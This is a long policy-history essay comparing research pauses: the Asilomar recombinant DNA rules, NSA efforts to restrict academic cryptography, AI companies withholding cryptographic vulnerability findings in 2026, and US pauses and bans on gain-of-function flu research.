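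The experiment that Berg gave up in 1971 shows how the Asilomar scheme worked. Because SV40 is an animal virus, the rules for animal viruses applied, and putting its whole genome into *E. coli* required a moderate-risk laboratory with gloves, safety cabinets, filtered vacuum lines and low air pressure. The bacterium and plasmid also had to be weakened versions shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory, and the experiment had to wait until such versions existed.

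The requirements were less strict if the researcher first purified a piece of the virus's DNA and showed that it did not make cells cancerous. The researcher could then use an ordinary plasmid and bacterium, but still needed a moderate-risk laboratory. Once weakened strains became available, the researcher could use them and move to a low-risk laboratory. But the scheme barred copying toxin genes, or DNA from highly dangerous germs, with the equipment and strains available in 1975. It therefore ended the general pause but kept a narrower one for the most dangerous experiments, and it gave researchers a reason to develop safer methods.

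### Federal money, a city's ban and the failed bills

The guidelines were not law, but on the day of their release NIH (1976) announced that they would govern its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research in the country and could withdraw support from anyone who ignored the rules. Other federal agencies then agreed to require the same of researchers they funded, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Because the US government already funded most of the research, it could restrict the work without taking over laboratories. It later attached conditions to its funding of research on dangerous flu viruses too.

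Private companies were a potential gap in the guidelines' coverage. Grace finds that they followed the guidelines voluntarily, and more rigorously than most universities did, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* instead says the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies compelled them to comply. The two explanations are partly compatible, because a company that would later need FDA approval for a drug had good reason to comply before anyone forced it to.

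Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, preferred guidelines to legislation because the agency could revise them quickly. Critics, including the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, saw a conflict of interest because the NIH would be regulating the research while paying for most of it. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop the research until the NIH had published a full assessment of its environmental effects. Fredrickson had issued the guidelines before that assessment was complete because he thought it most urgent to let research proceed.

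The biologists' agreement at Asilomar did not settle the question for people who lived near the laboratories. Some of the strongest resistance came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT. After contentious hearings, the city council imposed its own ban on the research. It then set up a review board made up mostly of nonscientists, and the city's biohazards committee inspected laboratories and reviewed the containment for proposed experiments.

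Fredrickson worried that researchers would face different rules in every city. His staff drafted a modest federal bill, mainly to override local rules for a limited time, but more ambitious proposals soon replaced it. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, none of which passed. Some members wanted strong penalties, others trusted scientists to regulate themselves, and others wanted to leave the matter to local governments.

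Disagreement in Congress was probably not the only reason the bills failed. Berg told Grace that interest in banning the research faded once people saw that it might lead to commercial products. Biologists had published appeals for restraint in *Science* and *Nature*, but by 1977 many of the same scientists opposed laws that would have made it compulsory. *Molecular Politics*, a history of British and American policy, covers the bills under the heading "Derailing Legislation" and treats biomedical research as an "affected industry".

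### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

The NIH did not substantially change the rules until the end of 1978. A revised version took effect in January 1979, easing containment requirements for work with *E. coli* and giving universities and other institutions more responsibility for enforcement. By then the government had also decided to add members of the public to the advisory committee.

The argument for relaxing the rules rested partly on biology. Scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous intestinal germ. Some of the evidence had already been presented at Asilomar, where Anderson and a British colleague reported that K-12 rarely passes plasmids to other gut bacteria. But Fredrickson writes that the debate there moved too fast for participants to absorb such points. More specialists in infectious disease might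 have helped them do so.

The NIH could also point out that no experiment with *E. coli* had caused harm, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If *n* experiments pass without an accident, one can be 95 percent confident only that the risk in each is below about 3/*n*, so 3,000 safe experiments would still be compatible with a risk of one in a thousand. A tumour might also take years to appear. And because researchers had worked under containment, the absence of harm could have been due to the containment rather than the safety of the organisms.

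The NIH sponsored some direct tests of the risk, including an experiment with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace cites, judged that such tests left open some central questions about new hazards. The case for relaxing the rules in 1979 therefore depended heavily on what scientists knew about K-12, and would not have applied to a bacterium that thrives in people.

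Later experience supported the decision. Biologists learned that microbes routinely take up foreign DNA in nature, which made laboratory hybrids seem less unnatural. In 2004 Berg wrote that researchers had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

### Testing the success story

MIRI published Grace's study to check whether Asilomar is rightly remembered as a case of scientists foreseeing a danger and reducing it. Grace concludes that the scientists achieved most of what they set out to do, but that the danger they feared turned out to be almost nonexistent. The pause is therefore good evidence that researchers can stop and agree on rules, but little evidence of whether those rules would have prevented a disaster.

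The weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. The geneticist George Church and colleagues later found that a disabled strain could survive by feeding on the contents of ordinary *E. coli* that had broken open, as might happen in a sewer. The physical and biological barriers could then fail together, and multiplying their effects would greatly overstate the protection they provided.

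Even barriers that work can be too weak for the worst dangers. Grace imagines organisms escaping about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an escape. The precautions would halve the harm from organisms that cause stomach aches, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable. Molecular biology was a small field, and the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that this made voluntary agreement easier than it would be today, when commercial pressure and competition are stronger. NIH funding explains why researchers obeyed the guidelines, but no funder enforced the pause itself. Researchers more likely accepted the pause because it disrupted little of their work. It covered two classes of experiment, most of the field could continue, and scientists could end it at a meeting that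 was already scheduled. Grace doubts that the same group would have accepted a much longer halt without strong evidence of danger, because many participants wanted to get on with their work and some believed that nobody should ever constrain science.

Nearly everyone who voted at Asilomar was a scientist, and many of them wanted to use the new technique. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that researchers tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack, who had raised the original alarm, said he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake. Science for the People, an activist group, sent the meeting an open letter asking for the pause to be extended until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

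Cohen and Boyer complained of the opposite pressure, and Cohen recalled that people who opposed the restrictions were afraid to say so. The rules did prove stricter than they needed to be, which supports his complaint. But the scientists also had a strong reason to look responsible, because they feared that Congress would act if they did not. Without that threat, a group with the same conflict of interest might well have written weaker rules.

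The omission of weapons is harder to defend. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of military uses and of the genetic engineering of people. The organisers thought they had no influence over germ warfare, and that ethical disputes would distract from laboratory safety. This narrow agenda probably helped them reach agreement in three and a half days. Yet the panel on plasmids wrote in its report that military use was perhaps the greatest hazard, and asked for a treaty against it.

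As the participants left Asilomar, a Soviet delegate told them that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month later, but it did not stop the secret Soviet weapons programme. After the Soviet Union collapsed, investigators learned that the programme's scientists had used recombinant DNA techniques. The claim that everyone observed the pause can be true only of research that other scientists could see.

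Some writing for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025 returned to these gaps. *Money and murder*, an essay that the Center for Genetics and Society republished, describes a "dark side" of the meeting but acknowledges that its safety rules still apply in the United States and influenced regulations worldwide. Scientists and others met at Asilomar again that February, this time with biological weapons on the agenda. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) says Berg was reluctant to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out, given the political fight that followed.

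## Academic cryptography and the NSA

The biologists at Asilomar wrote rules for themselves partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise impose them. Soon afterwards, the US government put pressure on cryptographers, but few of them believed that their research was dangerous. The pressure came mainly from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's communications and intercepts those of other countries. Until the mid-1970s, the agency had little reason to worry about American universities, where hardly anyone studied codes.

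### Public-key cryptography

In older systems, the sender and the receiver used the same secret key, so they had to exchange it safely, often by courier, before they could communicate. Every pair of people also needed a separate key, so a group of 1,000 would need 499,500 keys.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a solution to this problem. In public-key cryptography each person has two keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can use the published key to lock a message, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. The same 1,000 people need only 1,000 pairs of keys, and strangers can communicate privately without meeting.

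Diffie and Hellman also showed how two people could agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listened. Suppose Alice and Bob openly choose the numbers 23 and 5. Alice secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the 6th power, divides by 23 and announces the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15, does the same and announces 19. Alice then raises Bob's 19 to the 6th power, and Bob raises Alice's 8 to the 15th. Both divide their result by 23 and get a remainder of 2, which neither has announced. An eavesdropper could find this secret by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, too large for that to work.

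In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical system for encrypting and signing messages. *Scientific American* described it that August, and MIT offered the technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope.

The NSA worried that foreign governments could adopt codes it was unable to break, and that they might learn from published work on codebreaking that their existing codes were weak. The agency could not give examples of either danger without revealing whose messages it was reading. Its British counterpart, GCHQ, already knew that these ideas would be hard to contain. GCHQ mathematicians had secretly discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, and American academics found them independently within a few years.

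### The letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, whose members were about to discuss cryptography at a Cornell University symposium. He warned that sharing such work with foreigners without a licence could break arms-export rules. Meyer wrote as a private member of the institute, but reporters soon found that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee later accepted this.

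The letter had some effect even though it carried no legal force. MIT stopped mailing the RSA report while its lawyers considered the matter. At the symposium, Hellman presented his students' papers himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. The government prosecuted nobody. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that requiring scientists to get a licence before publishing their ideas on cryptography would be unconstitutional, but the rules stayed in force.

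Patent law gave officials a more direct power. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order covering an encryption device he had tried to patent. He faced up to two years in prison if he discussed the device. A group of inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a voice scrambler. Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and officials withdrew the order in June. They withdrew the Seattle order that autumn, after more bad publicity. Davida had done the work at a university without access to government secrets, so other academics saw the order as a threat to anyone in the field.

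### Voluntary review

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. In an interview with *Science* in 1978 and a speech in January 1979, he asked academics for a dialogue, an unusual step for an agency that rarely spoke in public. He argued that unrestricted publication could damage national security and that export and patent law were poor tools for preventing this. He also raised the possibility of a new law, with the secrecy rules for atomic energy as a precedent.

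The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to look for a compromise. Baum was one of its two chairs, and its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group proposed a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes and explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An advisory committee that included outside scientists would consider disputes, but authors could still publish whatever they liked.

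Davida dissented. He argued that the NSA had not shown that open research did any harm, that review would drive people out of the field, and that businesses and ordinary citizens needed good encryption to protect their data. He thought the agency should do its job the old-fashioned way and "stay ahead of others".

The scheme resembled Gregory Breit's wartime committee, except that it left the decision to each author rather than to journal editors. Some cryptographers sent in their papers, probably no more than a few hundred in the first years, and the NSA seldom objected. As the field grew, newcomers had no particular reason to take part, and by the end of the 1980s most researchers ignored the scheme.

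Two incidents show how little control remained. In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office issued a secrecy order on an identification method. Shamir and two colleagues had invented the method in Israel and already described it in lectures abroad. Officials soon withdrew the order. Two years later the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but a copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and civil-liberties campaigner, who posted it on the internet.

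### The export disputes

By the 1990s the dispute had moved from research papers to products. The government readily approved exports of encryption software only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key, then the American standard, had 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. American companies had to sell a weaker version abroad or to everyone, while foreign competitors could offer strong encryption.

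In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, which soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. MIT Press meanwhile printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan back into a computer. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but gave the government copies of the keys. Civil-liberties groups and technology companies opposed it, and hardly anyone bought it.

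Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 after officials told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the export rules before the rehearing. From January 2000, companies could export most retail encryption products after a technical review, and programmers could post open-source code if they notified the government. In April 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

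### Why the controls failed

The NSA never persuaded researchers that there was a danger. It would not describe the harm it feared, so cryptographers had to take its word, whereas Berg's colleagues could judge for themselves whether putting a tumour virus in a gut bacterium was safe. Many cryptographers also thought weak encryption was the greater danger, because it exposed banks and private citizens to theft and surveillance.

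Cryptography also had no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, which a physicist needed even after learning how to build a bomb. A mathematician could reproduce the Diffie–Hellman method with a pencil. Vermeer finds that ideas and other nonphysical assets are much harder to govern than physical ones, and that effective controls usually focus on physical assets. Foreign researchers could do the same mathematics beyond the reach of American law, so even if every American researcher had complied, publication could only have been delayed.

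Free-speech law mattered, but it probably would not have been enough alone. The Atomic Energy Act restricts ideas far more severely, and it has survived for decades under the same First Amendment. Atomic secrecy had a clear statute and a widely shared fear behind it, and no large industry needed to publish bomb designs. A growing industry did need encryption for online payments, and it lobbied against the export controls. The controls still kept strong encryption out of many mass-market products for much of the 1990s, long after the government had lost control of the research.

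### The AI findings of late 2026

In late 2026 AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography that they did not want to publish, though they did publish some other results. On 30 November Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new standards designed to resist quantum computers. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one paper weakened the long-term case for these systems, three strengthened it, and none posed an immediate threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that Anthropic showed the results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them.

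The withheld findings concern cryptography in current use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the systems that protect the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government. The new post-quantum standards do not share them.

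The public first heard of these discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed them and said they did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed a faster transition the same day.

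Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said it had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. Asked why the details were secret, he said that was a question "for NSA". Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems but insisted that it was not optional.

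### Who decided, and what would end the secrecy

| | Lattice results | Weaknesses in current systems | Further research on codebreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Published on 30 November | Companies withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly stopped |
| Who decided | Anthropic, after outside review | The companies, in consultation with the US government | The companies, reportedly at the NSA's request |
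| Release condition | Already published | None announced | None announced |

The companies have confirmed that they held back publication. Their joint statement describes "close consultation" with the government over what to disclose and when, and it does not mention a legal order. The evidence that they also paused further work is weaker. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause but that it was unclear whether all of them did. Two anonymous sources in a Reuters story said that all three had (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). They said Anthropic had held off since October and Google's research came to a near standstill in November. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

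OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such work and who sees the results, a very different response from the reaction to Meyer's letter in 1977. But the joint statement also endorses the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies have therefore defended withholding their methods while questioning whether stopping the work would help.

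Fear of theft is still one reason to stop research rather than just withhold papers, because someone could steal unpublished work from a company's computers. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worried that China might steal the research.

The most natural time to release the findings would be after the vulnerable systems have been replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. A US executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest, although officials may shorten those deadlines. Even then, publication would do some harm. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and new cryptography cannot protect messages that have already been copied. If officials want to protect old messages too, they may have reason to keep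 the findings secret long after 2035.

The secrecy also makes the replacement harder to plan. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that organisations may rush the change and disable important systems if they lack solid information. Naming the affected algorithms would help them decide what to replace first, but it would also show attackers where to look for weaknesses.

### Whether control will last this time

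According to sources cited by Geo News, the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and let the agency see significant findings first. It is unclear whether the rules would be binding. Binding rules would go well beyond the 1981 scheme, which let authors publish over the agency's objections. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work, much as the 1987 order would have silenced inventors in Israel.

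The NSA has some advantages that it lacked in the 1970s. Few companies have models capable of this research, so officials can reach most of the American work by calling a few of them, and the companies agree that the findings are sensitive. But Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within months, just as GCHQ and Stanford had each discovered public-key cryptography, which suggests that others will find the weaknesses too.

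How long that would take is uncertain. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. In that time, a Chinese laboratory that kept working could have closed about two-thirds of the gap in cryptography. The comparison is rough because the 90 days refer to models in general. A better model could also let the American companies catch up quickly once they resumed.

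Soghoian also objects to leaving the decision with a codebreaking agency, since it may want to exploit a weakness that everyone else needs to fix. He wants people outside the intelligence agencies to have a say in whether such weaknesses stay secret. The Study Group's plan at least provided for outside scientists to hear disputes, but neither the companies nor the agencies have announced anything similar for the findings of 2026.

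## The pauses on research that makes flu viruses more transmissible

In December 2011, US officials asked two scientific journals to leave details out of papers on bird flu because someone might use them to make a virus capable of causing a pandemic. These officials could state their concern plainly, whereas the NSA had asked cryptographers to hold back results without describing the harm it feared. The US government had also paid for the flu research. Flu researchers responded by voluntarily pausing their work in January 2012, and the government stopped funding some work of the same kind in October 2014. A third suspension began in 2025 and appeared to be still in force in early December 2026.

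### What the experiments were for

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people. In the early 2000s it killed more than 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, but it rarely spread between people. Virologists worried that it might evolve to spread easily while staying as deadly. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, tried to find out which genetic changes would let it spread among mammals. Health officials could then look for those changes in viruses collected from animals, which might give them early warning of a dangerous strain.

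Both groups answered the question by creating viruses that spread in ferrets. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Fouchier announced the result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011 and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Critics feared that the virus might escape from a laboratory or that someone might copy the experiment from the published paper.

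The groups had acted with permission. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* shows that the work fitted research priorities that an NIH panel had set in 2006 and the World Health Organization (WHO) had set in 2009. NIH had raised its spending on flu research from $196 million to $261 million in one year, partly to learn how flu viruses adapt to new hosts and start to spread.

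The security review came much later, after the groups had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The editors asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US government panel whose 25 voting members cover fields from microbiology to law enforcement. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, nobody had previously withheld the results of publicly funded research at that stage because of possible misuse.

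The board recommended cutting the details that would let others repeat the work. On 20 December the government asked both journals to publish only the main conclusions, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). The journals were willing to do so if someone found a way to get the details to scientists who needed them. Restricting publication could not prevent an accident, because the viruses already existed.

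### The researchers' own pause

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues announced in *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (2012) that they would stop the experiments for 60 days. The 39 signatories included Kawaoka and several researchers from US government laboratories. They agreed not to do any work that would make highly dangerous H5N1 strains more transmissible in mammals, or to experiment with the live viruses that already spread in ferrets. Like the Berg letter of 1974, the statement left most of the field free to continue. It did not mention delaying the two papers.

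CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), a report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes how the pause came about. Paul Keim, who chaired the biosecurity board, promoted the idea with Fouchier and Kawaoka, modelling it partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium. Fouchier said it was "a pity that it has come to this" and admitted that the organisers were worried the government might otherwise stop the research.

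The signatories wanted time to explain the benefits of their work and their safety measures, and for governments to "find the best solutions for opportunities and challenges". They did not specify what a solution would look like or who would approve one, so this was hardly a release condition. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded both studies, said researchers were wary of an open-ended moratorium and that 60 days was a reasonable start. Michael Osterholm, a member of the biosecurity board, praised the pause but doubted anyone could agree on an international plan so quickly.

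Osterholm was right about the timing, and the researchers extended the pause. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that governments had now obtained careful safety analyses. Those analyses disagreed, with a Dutch commission finding an enhanced version of the second-highest level of laboratory containment adequate and Canada's public health agency requiring the highest level for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people. The three researchers still wrote that the conditions for resuming "have been met in some countries" (quoted in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

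In January 2013 the original signatories and one more scientist declared the pause over. Their letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, made an exception for the United States and for American-funded work abroad, because the US government had not yet decided its terms for the research. Researchers in the Netherlands, Canada, China and elsewhere could start again, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*.

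Ending the pause country by country respected national law but was poorly suited to the danger, because a flu pandemic that began in the least careful laboratory would spread beyond the country that had approved the research. The people at risk therefore included many whose governments had set stricter rules or none.

The signatories had announced no inspections, though a researcher who broke the pause would probably have struggled to publish the results, as with the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. NIH and the other American agencies that did or funded such work had also promised to observe the pause, which gave it more official support than the 1974 moratorium had at first. But the government left the terms to the researchers, who also decided when they had met them.

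### Whether the benefits outweighed the risks

In an interview for WGBH's *scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013), Fouchier said that 40 of the world's leading flu experts seemed to think the benefits of the work outweighed the risks. But all 40 signatories worked on flu, and some wanted to restart their own experiments. Their agreement is weak evidence of what specialists in laboratory accidents or biological weapons would have concluded.

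The letter offered a better argument, that H5N1 might evolve to spread among mammals in nature whatever the researchers did. This is a good reason to find out which mutations to look for, but it doesn't establish that the research prevents more harm than it risks. That depends on how much the knowledge helps and how often laboratories fail to contain the virus.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a natural H5N1 pandemic is 1 percent a year, and that knowing the dangerous mutations would reduce the expected harm by 5 percent. If an escaped virus would be as deadly as a natural one, the research is worth an added risk of up to 0.05 percent a year, or one in 2,000. One laboratory with a one in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year would be below that limit. Ten such laboratories would have a combined risk of about one in 1,000 and exceed it, unless the other nine also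 added to the benefit. Each virologist could therefore be right to think one laboratory safe enough while the field as a whole was too dangerous.

Supporters and critics disagreed about both the benefits and the risks of the research. WHO was concerned about the two experiments, but expected such studies to continue under proper conditions because they could help reduce the threat from H5N1. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) similarly warned in July 2026 that broad restrictions would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead of a ban.

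The research helps surveillance, but the benefit is easy to overstate. Officials have to collect the right virus, notice the mutation and act on it before the virus spreads, and a virus may become more transmissible through mutations that no laboratory has tried. The benefit to vaccines is also uncertain, since manufacturers can work on vaccines against strains already found in birds without first making those strains more transmissible.

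Publishing the results creates a separate risk, because the details that would help a health agency recognise a dangerous virus might also help somebody make one. A laboratory can end the risk of an accident by destroying its viruses, but published details cannot be withdrawn once people have read them. Sharing them only with approved scientists, as the biosecurity board wanted, would have reduced this risk, but someone would have had to decide who counted as approved in dozens of countries. Both papers were published while the researchers' pause was still in effect.

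### From a funding pause to case-by-case review

In October 2014 the US government paused federal funding for certain gain-of-function research so that officials could assess the risks and benefits. Unlike the earlier voluntary pause, which 39 researchers had signed, this one did not depend on researchers' agreement, and laboratories that continued the work risked losing future funding. It lasted until December 2017, about three times as long as the researchers' own pause.

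After the pause, proposals were instead reviewed one at a time, under guidance on the "care and oversight" of potential pandemic pathogens. This moved the main safety decision to a more useful point, before an experiment had produced anything. In 2011, the biosecurity board had seen the flu papers only after the work was finished.

Few projects entered the new review, partly because of how it was designed. It covered only research on pathogens thought capable of causing a pandemic, and the agencies that funded the research decided which projects met the definition. They may have been too lenient in excluding some. The small number of reviews could therefore mean that dangerous proposals were rare or that the agencies were missing them.

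A 2024 policy combined this system with older rules on research that could be misused. It required scientists and their institutions to sort risky projects into two categories, the second of which covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and was supervised more closely. According to guidance from COGR, an association of American research universities, NIH planned to require annual reports on projects in the first category and reports every six months on those in the second. Universities were still setting up the necessary committees and training when the government changed its policy.

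### The order of May 2025 and the ban on funding

By 2025 the argument was no longer mainly about flu. Some people believed the virus behind the covid pandemic came from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to wild or farmed animals. In May President Trump ordered NIH and other agencies to suspend federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function research". In its *Implementation Update* that month, NIH encouraged all life scientists to check their own projects. In June it gave the researchers it funded until the end of the month, less than two weeks, to report any such work it had not already identified, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

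NIH said it would resume funding once the oversight system required by the order was working. The suspension therefore could not end until officials finished a policy, whatever scientists found in the meantime, and finishing it took more than a year. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, replaced the 2024 policy and the earlier rules folded into it, including those of 2017.

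The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The policy applies to any biological agent, whereas the earlier system covered only those with pandemic potential. It also bans federal funding for making mirror organisms. Proposals that might fall under the ban must go to a single independent review body, whose members may not have conflicts of interest. The body should normally advise within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or for national security.

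NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, says the suspension will end once agencies have issued their own guidance and the review body exists. The policy gave agencies until 18 October, 90 days, to set up the body. It set two different deadlines for the guidance, 120 days (17 November 2026) in one passage and 180 days (16 January 2027) in another. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, includes NIH notices up to 16 November and still tells researchers to watch for the guidance. NIH does not appear to have issued it by early December, so the funding ban has been adopted but not yet put into practice, and the older suspension keeps the projects stopped.

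| | Researchers' pause | Funding pause | Suspension under the 2025 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who began it | 39 flu researchers | US government | US president |
| What stopped | Experiments making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Federal funding for certain gain-of-function research | Federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Release condition | 60 days for discussion, later extended | An assessment of risks and benefits | New guidance and a working review body |
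| Who judged it met | The researchers | US government | US government |
| When it ended | January 2013, except for American-funded work | December 2017 | Apparently still in force in early December 2026 |

### Deciding what counts as dangerous

The 2026 policy lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. It bans research that aims at one of these outcomes, achieves it or has "a substantial risk" of achieving it, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that "could potentially" have such an outcome can be funded after review. The policy explains "potential" as a non-trivial likelihood, as judged by relevant experts, but gives no number for either that likelihood or a "substantial" risk. A biologist who sees a 5 percent chance that a virus will become more transmissible can't tell from the wording whether the experiment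 is banned.

A footnote makes the line between allowed and banned research even harder to find. Under it, reviewers weigh the possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm, so a generous reviewer could approve research that the ban seems to exclude. The policy also requires scientists to submit a plan for reducing the risks, but specifies that this is not a plan for carrying out even potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, although the review exists to decide which of those projects to fund. The policy probably means that scientists should change an experiment until it is no longer dangerous, though this may remove the part that made it informative.

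The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of such work, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, is more critical and expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. The article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain stopped and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen.

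The tuberculosis projects are good evidence that the suspension covered much more than the experiments that caused alarm in 2011. But a narrow list wouldn't necessarily be better, because it can miss a germ that nobody thought to add. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* argues for defining the experiments of concern more precisely. That would help most with clear cases, such as deliberately making a deadly flu virus more transmissible, and less with experiments whose results nobody can predict.

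Deciding who should choose which experiments to stop is similarly difficult. Flu researchers knew which experiments mattered, but they also wanted to do them, and their pause ended on terms that suited them. Officials with no stake in the work had less reason to protect it and stopped much more. The ban on conflicts of interest in the new review body deals with self-interest, but its members will need to know enough of the science to avoid stopping too much research.

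### Work that funding rules don't reach

The researchers' pause applied to everyone who agreed to it, regardless of who funded their work, while a funding rule applies to anyone who wants the money, whether or not they agree. According to the 2026 policy, stopping all such research by Americans would require a new law. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* notes that the government has left privately funded work to an interagency group. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced a bill to put independent oversight into law.

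Federal money still gives the government some influence over private projects. A university that receives federal life-science funding must report once a year on potentially dangerous work paid for by others. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules. Ignoring them may hurt its chances of getting federal money later, but that matters little to a company that never intends to apply.

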